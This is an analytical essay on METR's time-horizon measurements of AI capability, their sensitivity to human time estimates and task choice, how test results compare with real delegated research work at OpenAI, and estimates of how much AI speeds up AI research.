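In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It added no other models until November, though developers released several stronger ones in the meantime.

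On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models still lag on the judgement tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

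These figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. Version 1.1 gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. If the horizon rose from there to 40 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra appeared, it doubled 2.9 times in ten months, or once every 3.4 months. The comparison is rough, because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks and "about a working week" is imprecise.

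Some coverage of the update has confused the figures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), for instance, gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, but the original paper's main result was seven. Four is close to what version 1.1 shows for the period since 2023, so a reader who compares "four months" with 3.6 could wrongly conclude that the trend has barely changed since METR began.

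### Errors in the human times

METR's graph depends on accurate human completion times, which are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the first suite, but for only 5 of the 31 in version 1.1. The rest are estimates. Faisal reports that human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates. Long tasks are hard to time because about four people usually attempt each one. A 30-hour task could therefore require 120 hours of skilled work, and some of the four would probably fail.

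METR's estimates of how long a task takes people leave out failed attempts, so they can understate its difficulty. If three engineers finish a task in two hours each and a fourth gives up after six, METR records two hours, although the task was evidently harder than that for some skilled people. In the first suite, people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, took the failures into account and found horizons 28 to 47% longer. But METR notes that its contractors lack the background that professionals have in their daily work, so their times probably overstate how long an expert would need, which would make the horizons too long.

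ErnestScribbler also tested how much uncertainty in the human times affects the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a five-hour horizon might really be anywhere from about two to eleven and a half hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

If every human time is too long by the same factor, then so is every horizon. On a logarithmic graph, the whole line shifts without changing its slope. The horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both be wrong, but the ratio between them would be right. Kwa and colleagues similarly argue that if a suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks for their length, all the models get longer horizons, so the trend is more reliable than any single point on it.

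However, the doubling time is wrong if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would cause such an error. If a task listed at 16 hours would really take a typical contractor 32, progress from one-hour tasks to tasks like it would be five doublings instead of four, and the true doubling time would be a fifth shorter than measured. If the estimates for long tasks were too high, the true doubling time would be longer.

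Something like this seems to have happened on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The benchmark's human times are annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had had a few hours to get to know the code. For the easiest fixes, these estimates were much shorter than the times METR's contractors took. This made the weaker models' horizons too short, which exaggerated the growth from weak models to strong ones.

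The case is a reason for caution about the newest measurements, because METR's suite also relies increasingly on estimates of how long tasks take people. Estimates for week-long tasks could be off by a factor of two without anyone noticing, since almost nobody has been paid to spend a week on one. The 10% figure therefore applies best to the years when METR timed people on most of its tasks.

### Changing the tasks

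The move to version 1.1 shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. These are METR's estimates, in minutes, for the same models on both suites, with 95% intervals.

| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
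| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

The new estimates were lower for older models and higher for newer ones, which made the trend steeper, even though each was within its old interval or very close to it. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the first suite and 59 times on version 1.1. The two models came out 21 months apart, so the same pair of models implies a doubling every 5.2 months on the first suite and every 3.6 months on version 1.1.

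This weakens the argument that errors move all the models together, which held for the kinds of error that Kwa and colleagues simulated but not for this revision. About two-thirds of the tasks in version 1.1 came from the first suite, some in revised form, so an entirely new suite might have changed the results more. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rules for selecting them. It considers the new suite better overall, and the removal of confusing tasks and faulty scoring programs supports that.

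METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, and it checked the effect of the switch by running the old tasks on both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes on the new system, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old system, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. METR concluded that the switch accounted for a fairly small part of the overall change.

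The larger suite made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the first suite and 2.3 times on version 1.1. But the improvement did not last long. Opus 4.6 was released less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its upper limit was more than five times its estimate.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

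METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for a model by the same amount with each doubling of its human time. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and used the models' results to estimate how difficult each task was for AI.

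The line was close to straight over most of its length, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within this range, the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether a model can do it. A model needs only a small improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but a much larger improvement to go from 30 minutes to five hours, which is also a tenfold increase.

To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups. They fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the AI models' results on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every group. Both of their statistical models predicted the results better than the straight line on all 12 measures. For the straight line, they used a version of METR's method that gives every AI model the same *β*, which did better than the original method on 11 of the 12 measures.

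Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their revised horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The finding therefore casts doubt mainly on how the graph shows progress in 2023 and 2024. That still matters for anyone fitting a trend that starts in those years.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and one of their results partly supports METR's graph. Their method also scores each model's ability directly, without reference to human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons do. By assuming a straight line, METR seems to have drawn an accurate graph of general ability at these tasks, though its labels in minutes are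 somewhat wrong in the middle.

That may reassure someone who wants to know whether models are improving steadily, but it is a problem for a forecaster. The time horizon was attractive because its units mean something outside the test, so a threshold such as "one month of work" makes sense. If the graph really shows an ability score, the forecaster has to convert the score into working time, and the conversion varies.

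Critics of the Epoch Capabilities Index doubt that its points are equal steps in ability. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis extends this objection to every measure of AI capability. The flat stretch suggests that the objection applies to task length too, since each added minute does not seem to represent an equal step in ability.

The relationship could also bend again for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume the straight line continues beyond that. If tasks between one week and one month were about equally difficult for AI, a modest improvement would make the horizon jump from a week to a month. If difficulty rose steeply instead, perhaps because longer projects need more planning, the horizon could stall while the models kept improving. Their method could reveal either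 pattern, but only if the human times are right, and most of the times for tasks this long are estimates.

### Other domains and other task sets

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and models are unusually good at software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different horizons at any given date, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A model with an eight-hour horizon in programming could have a horizon of minutes in another kind of office work, so the statement "AI has a horizon of a week" is incomplete without the type of task.

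Mathematics provides a test on different material. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a well-known collection of maths problems that people solve by writing programs. It compares the usual S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which success decays exponentially with human time. The simpler curve is what one would expect if a model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work:

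*p* = 2^(−*t* / *h*)

The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size, but they have different implications for reliability. With the exponential curve, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, a smaller gap than METR found. On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, the exponential curve gives a 6% chance of success, compared with 20% for the S-shaped curve in the invented example. The paper recommends treating a horizon as a summary of a model's performance on one set of problems, which depends on the people timed and the tasks chosen, rather than as a fixed property of the model.

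*BRIDGE* (2026) describes a way to estimate horizons for benchmarks whose tasks nobody has timed. It reverses METR's procedure by estimating human times from models' results. It first calculates each task's difficulty from which models succeed at it, as Epoch AI's index does. On METR's tasks, this difficulty closely follows the logarithm of human time (*R*² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. A task two units harder than a one-hour task should therefore take a person about five hours.

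The same conversion gives estimated human times for four other benchmarks, covering software fixes, machine learning competitions, professional office work and hacking. For two of them, SWE-bench Verified and the hacking benchmark Cybench, the results can be compared with recorded or annotated human times. Estimating times this way is far cheaper than paying engineers for thousands of hours. But the conversion is based on METR's tasks, so any errors in METR's human times carry over, and its straight line doesn't account for the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian later found. There is also no particular reason why an office task that is as difficult for AI as a two-hour programming task should take a person two hours, as the conversion assumes.

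In some fields, the time a task takes people barely predicts how hard it is for AI models. When METR staff tried the method on questions about videos, they found only a weak relationship between how long a question took people and how often models got it right. They concluded that the time horizon was not a sound measure for these questions. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found a weak relationship across a broad range of labour-market tasks.

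One could still calculate a horizon from such data, and it might even rise over time. But a model with a two-hour horizon would be only slightly worse at four-hour tasks than at one-hour tasks, so doubling the horizon would mean very little. Nguyen and Fithian suggest checking for this by plotting a model's chance of success separately for tasks of different lengths. If the lines lie close together, human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. They expect this may be the case in robotics, where picking up a wet glass takes a person a second but can be hard for a robot.

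## Checking test results against real work

According to METR's November 2026 figures, the best models can finish test tasks that take a person about a working week. Whether they can also finish a week of ordinary work depends on the test's *external validity*, the extent to which its results hold for work outside the test. Several groups have checked this directly, and all found that models do worse on real work. The size of the gap is disputed, and so is whether it is growing.

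### How test tasks differ from jobs

A typical METR task comes with complete instructions, needs little background knowledge and has a result that a program can score. METR points out that most jobs are not like this. Someone who maintains a company's payment system relies on old conversations and years of familiarity with the code, has to work with other people, and may not learn for months whether a decision was right. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that most AI benchmarks have the same limits. One reason is that paying an expert to read every result would be very expensive. METR's evaluation of a single model, for example, takes about a thousand runs.

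Tasks that a program can score are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning, so training tends to bring the largest gains in the abilities that benchmarks measure best. Choosing a research direction is harder to train because it may take a year to learn whether a choice was right, so a model can't be rewarded for it thousands of times a day.

Benchmark designers tend to aim just beyond what the best models can do, which may add to the bias. METR mostly makes tasks that models may be able to do within one or two years, so its tests are less likely to include work where models have made no progress for years (METR, 2026).

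For tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, a task's length does not always predict success. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, models did no worse on the better-paid jobs, which presumably take longer.

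METR warned about this gap when it announced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It said that the models of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote assistant.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues looked for the effect within METR's own tasks. They listed 16 features that make work "messy" and scored each of the longer tasks one point per feature. For example, a task is messier if a mistake cannot be undone, if the situation changes during the work, or if the instructions leave out how the result will be judged. These tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

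METR then compared the models' success on each task with what its length predicted. Success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. If a task's length predicts a 60% success rate, the prediction would fall to about 20% for a task five points messier. Extending this pattern to work as messy as a research paper is guesswork, since METR had no tasks that messy.

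Messiness lowered the models' success at any given time, but they improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. This is the best early evidence that the trend carries over to messier work, although even the messier half was less messy than most office work.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Software projects allow a more direct check, because the people who run them, called *maintainers*, routinely decide whether a proposed change is good enough to use. They may reject code that passes every automated test because it is hard to read, lacks documentation or breaks something the tests don't cover.

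In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests about 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use. METR's reviewers found missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task. The model's work therefore had some value, but the 38% pass rate overstates how often an employer would receive code that was ready to use.

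METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR compared the AI's approval rate with this figure, so if maintainers approved 34% of the AI's test-passing changes, that would count as half the human rate. The estimate of one half already includes this correction.

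The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the models because they had only one attempt, while a human developer whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again. METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The models were also from 2024 and 2025, so the share may be different now.

Rejections on this scale would greatly reduce a model's time horizon. If a model passes the tests on 80% of 15-minute tasks, its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. But if reviewers reject half of its passing work at every task length, its success rate on those tasks falls to 40%. Its success rate can't exceed 50% on tasks of any length, so it has no 80% horizon. In practice, reviewers probably reject a smaller share of the work on very short tasks, but the 80% horizon still depends heavily on who decides what counts as success.

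### Tasks that need judgement

In the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks closer to the parts of AI research that a program can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged whether they would be worth using. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

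The models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR rated all models "clearly below the bar", and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The new rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless work can be above the bar without being something METR would use. Either way, a forecaster who knows only that no design was useful would miss a year of progress.

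It is too early to extend this progress into a trend. Faisal notes that METR has only a few judgement tasks. Two verbal ratings a year apart don't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### Success on delegated work at OpenAI

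OpenAI has published some of the most detailed data on how often AI succeeds at real research tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI agent classifies the tasks that researchers have given to coding agents as successes or failures, using whatever evidence of the outcome it can find. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and groups the rest by how long they would probably have taken a person.

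In November, OpenAI published a follow-up with data up to October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring jobs may be shorter, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, a forecast of when AI will automate "AI research" covers jobs at which agents have very different success rates.

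These percentages could be too high or too low. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes them too high, since the agent can find evidence that a program runs more easily than evidence that an analysis was sound. Counting only unaided work makes agents look less useful than they are. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If this was still true in October, agents with some help finished more than 70% of these tasks.

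The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of open-ended ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 50%. If researchers learn to delegate mostly routine work, say four tasks in five, the rate rises to 68% without any improvement in the agents. The choice of tasks can also hide improvement. If the agents improve to 90% on routine tasks and 40% on open-ended ones, and researchers respond by making four in five delegated tasks open-ended, the overall rate is again 50%.

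The Rundown AI reports that the mix of tasks at OpenAI changed, so better delegation may explain part of the rise. In September, OpenAI had found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to hide progress. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. To separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks, someone would have to give old and new agents the same sample of real tasks.

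### Naam's comparison

The writer and investor Ramez Naam used these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly wrong. In his comparison, the 80% horizon that benchmarks imply is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

The comparison has four steps:

1. Take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers many models that METR has not tested.
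2. Convert the score into an 80% time horizon, using the relationship between the two measures in earlier models.
3. From the company's data on real tasks, estimate the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time.
4. Divide the first horizon by the second.

OpenAI's published percentages are enough for a rough version of the third step. The table is based on fitting METR's S-shaped curve through the success rates for the two groups of tasks, as if the tasks took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

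| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure agrees with Naam's. Faisal reports Naam's horizons as about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. The close match is partly luck, because reaching 16 minutes means extending a curve far beyond the two points it passes through. But it shows that Naam's low number comes from OpenAI's success rates, not from an unusual method.

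Naam also makes two comparisons that are less favourable to the benchmarks. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as those observed for OpenAI and 114 times as long as those observed for Google. An estimate for the best models from any company on September 1 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure and 177 times Google's. OpenAI's central figure must therefore be about 12 minutes, slightly below the adjusted one. The factors of 33 and 41 are fairer to the benchmarks because they compare each company's data with estimates for matching models.

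### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from readers, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong index. It was not designed to measure working time, and any error in the conversion would grow as the conversion is extended to stronger models. METR's November results provide a check. If the best models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon should be roughly 7 to 10 hours. Multiplying OpenAI's 12 or 16 minutes by 33 gives 6.6 or 8.8 hours, so the index's factor of 33 seems reasonable, but the 26.7-hour estimate is harder to defend.

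Another objection is that some tasks researchers delegate are impossible for any agent or person, because a file may be missing or the idea behind an experiment may be wrong. Test designers try to remove such tasks from their tests. Even a small share of them shortens an 80% horizon considerably, because agents must then succeed at nearly all the other tasks to reach 80%.

If a tenth of tasks are impossible at every length, OpenAI's implied 80% horizon for October rises from 16 to 26 minutes. If a fifth are, it rises to 44 minutes, and the gap shrinks from 33-fold to about 12-fold. Mistakes by the AI agent that judges success would have much the same effect if it often marked good work as a failure. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a good part of the gap, but they could explain all of it only if they made up an implausibly large share of the tasks.

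The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Its lead on public tests is much too small to account for a factor of 33. That factor is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points at the five points per doubling that Epoch AI originally found, but Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by only three points in software engineering. Anthropic might still get much better results from unreleased models or better internal tools. Naam answers that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's and should do so, which is reasonable but doesn't settle whether Anthropic is that far ahead.

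All of Naam's observed horizons also fall in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. If real research tasks follow the same pattern, a small loss of ability could reduce a horizon from 30 minutes to 9. The ratio of 41 would then be correct as a ratio of minutes but would exaggerate how much less able the models are at real work.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. At 50%, the October data imply a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, about one-eighteenth of METR's working week. That gap is still huge, but only about half the size of the one in Naam's headline. Real tasks differ in many ways besides length, so success falls more slowly as they get longer, and this flatter curve puts the 80% horizon far below the 50% one.

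### A lower level or slower growth

If horizons on real work are always 33 times shorter than on tests, forecasts should be later by a fixed amount, because models need five more doublings to handle real tasks of the same length. That takes 18 months at METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or about three years at the older rate of one every seven months. A forecaster can allow for this gap by raising the threshold, for instance from a test horizon of one week to 33 weeks.

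Slower growth on real work would be much more serious, because the gap would widen every year. Naam argues that this is happening, since OpenAI's observed 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. METR's trend cannot explain all of that increase, because with a doubling time of 3.6 months, test horizons grow by a factor of about 2.2 in four months. The gap would not triple even if OpenAI's agents had made no progress on real tasks. Some of the change probably comes from which models or forecasts Naam compared.

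OpenAI's own four success rates support both a slow forecast and a fast one, depending on the success threshold. Between March and October, the implied 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of about a year and a half. The implied 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. If both trends continued, AI would reach 80% success on week-long tasks in about 11 years and 50% success in less than two years.

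The 50% trend deserves more weight because it stays close to the task lengths OpenAI reported on. The 80% trend depends on the slope of a line through two points, and a slight change in the mix of tasks can alter that slope. But seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, are not enough to establish the growth rate on real work.

Other evidence is also mixed. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis and METR's messiness ratings both suggest that growth rates are more robust than levels, but both rely on METR's own tasks. In the maintainer study, the share of changes that reviewers would accept seemed to rise more slowly than the share that passed the tests, though the evidence was weak. Reinforcement learning is a reason to expect such a difference, at least until developers find a good way to reward work that no program can check.

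## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The gap between tests and real work matters most in AI research itself, because past trends understate future progress if AI speeds up its own development. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extending the recent trend of 14 points a year gives a gain of 28 points over two years, but if AI tools doubled the pace after the first year, the gain would be 42 points. Forecasters therefore try to measure AI's contribution separately. The recent trend already includes the help AI has given so far, though, so adding the whole speed-up to it would count some of that help twice and overstate future progress.

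This contribution is usually called *uplift*, the factor by which AI tools multiply the speed or output of the people using them. People reporting uplift often confuse the speed-up of a single task, of a researcher's labour as a whole, and of overall AI progress. Suppose AI lets a researcher write code ten times as fast, and coding used to fill half the working week. The same week's work now takes 55% of a week, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast. Overall progress speeds up even less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and part of the improvement in models comes from larger training runs rather than better ideas. Progress might be only 1.2 times as fast, so the same company could accurately report an uplift of 10, 1.8 or 1.2, depending on which speed-up it measured.

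### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure how much AI speeds up tasks without relying on anyone's opinion. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

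The slowdown was measured in developers who knew their code very well and used early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers today. The developers' mistake is more relevant now, because much of the later evidence on uplift comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

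| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both new intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw figures, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more reluctant.

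If developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can miss most of the effect. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 50% on a third of them and by 5% on the rest. AI then saves 20% overall, but the trial will measure a saving of only 5% if the developer submits none of the first third. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the second trial, starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and gets 20% after correcting for missing tasks and developers. It deliberately uses assumptions that lean towards large speed-ups, so 20% is not a best guess.

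Timing the work had also become harder. Some developers worked on one task while an agent worked on another, so it was unclear how long either took. METR considered giving everyone the same fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second design would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would deter the keenest AI users even more, and their uplift matters most to forecasters.

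### Asking the people who use it

Surveys are cheap, and companies can run them on staff who would refuse to give up AI for a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026. It asked how much faster they worked with AI and, separately, how much more value they produced. The two can differ. Someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, which is a large gain in speed. But the dashboard may add little to the project, and the person would never have spent a week on it.

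The median answer was 3× for speed and between 1.4× and 2× for value, depending on the wording. In one version of the value question, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their employer would need to hire to replace them. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3× for March 2025 and expected 2.5× by March 2027.

Several facts suggest that these answers are too high. METR's first trial measured a slowdown in the same months for which respondents remembered a 30% gain, although it studied different people and measured time, not value. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know the earlier results best, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people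 METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

AI companies' surveys of their own staff have similar problems. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median employee reported a fourfold gain in output. Four of the 18 people the company asked said its model Claude Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher, given three months of work on the surrounding software. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought that report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

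### Counting agents, code and experiments

OpenAI has published data on how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000. Until June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

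The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that this rose along with use of its coding agent, Codex, but its supply of computing power had also grown a lot, and either could explain the increase. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped its help sessions because attendance had fallen. This is small but useful evidence, since people stop asking for help only if they are getting it elsewhere.

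These counts measure activity, and a researcher with cheap agents may try many ideas that were not worth trying. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these counts, because work that agents cannot do will take up a growing share of researchers' time. The agents' success rate on delegated tasks is more informative, though it depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

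OpenAI's November report includes an internal capability index, the OpenAI ECI, as a measure of research output alongside code and experiments. The index is closer to what a forecaster needs, because writing more code does not raise it unless the models improve. But it also rises when the company trains a larger model, so it does not isolate AI's contribution. It also lags, because a better research method does not raise the index until someone uses it to train a model.

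### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much more research this represents, using a standard formula from economics called Cobb-Douglas. If code output rises by a factor *M*, coding used to take a share *β* of researchers' time, and AI helps with nothing else, then

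labour uplift = *M*^*β*

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. The value of *β* is a rough guess based on asking people. The uplift would be 1.9 if *β* were 0.3, and 4.3 if it were 0.7.

Kwa then tested whether the answer depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as planning and interpreting experiments. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, because researchers who no longer spent any time coding would have only twice as long for everything else. The eightfold increase in code output rules this out. If extra code is a fairly poor substitute, researchers must be coding about 23 times as fast while spending only 17% of their time on it. If it is a good substitute, they could be coding about five times as fast for 83% of their time. The uplift is between 2.7 and 3 in both cases.

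The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI made Anthropic's code 1.8 times as long per task, in the middle of that range, the company's real output rose only 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Researchers may also be producing code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing a project's dependencies. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

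Kwa converted the uplift in labour into research speed using a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power a weight of 0.45. An uplift of 2.8 then makes research 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of 3.5.

Better records would narrow these estimates. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing rather than salaries. Data on working time would show whether Anthropic's researchers had moved towards or away from coding, which Kwa could not determine.

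### What agents can improve on their own

None of these figures shows whether agents can make research progress without people. METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It measured each agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which paying people becomes better value than paying for the agent. Agents usually find the easy improvements cheaply and then get stuck, while people keep making progress.

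Based on interviews with two regular contributors, METR estimated that cutting the training time by 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,400. METR then gave agents the record-holding program from March 2026, which trains the model in under 90 seconds, and spent more than $10,000 on their attempts to improve it. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. Apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but by METR's figures for human work, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to a gain of only about 1.2%.

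So in July 2026, agents working alone were making little difference to this problem. The test doesn't cover people working with agents, which is how most researchers use AI. Companies have also released stronger models since.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving and then estimate how much of any acceleration comes from AI. METR did this at Anthropic over eleven weeks from August to October 2026. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

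METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

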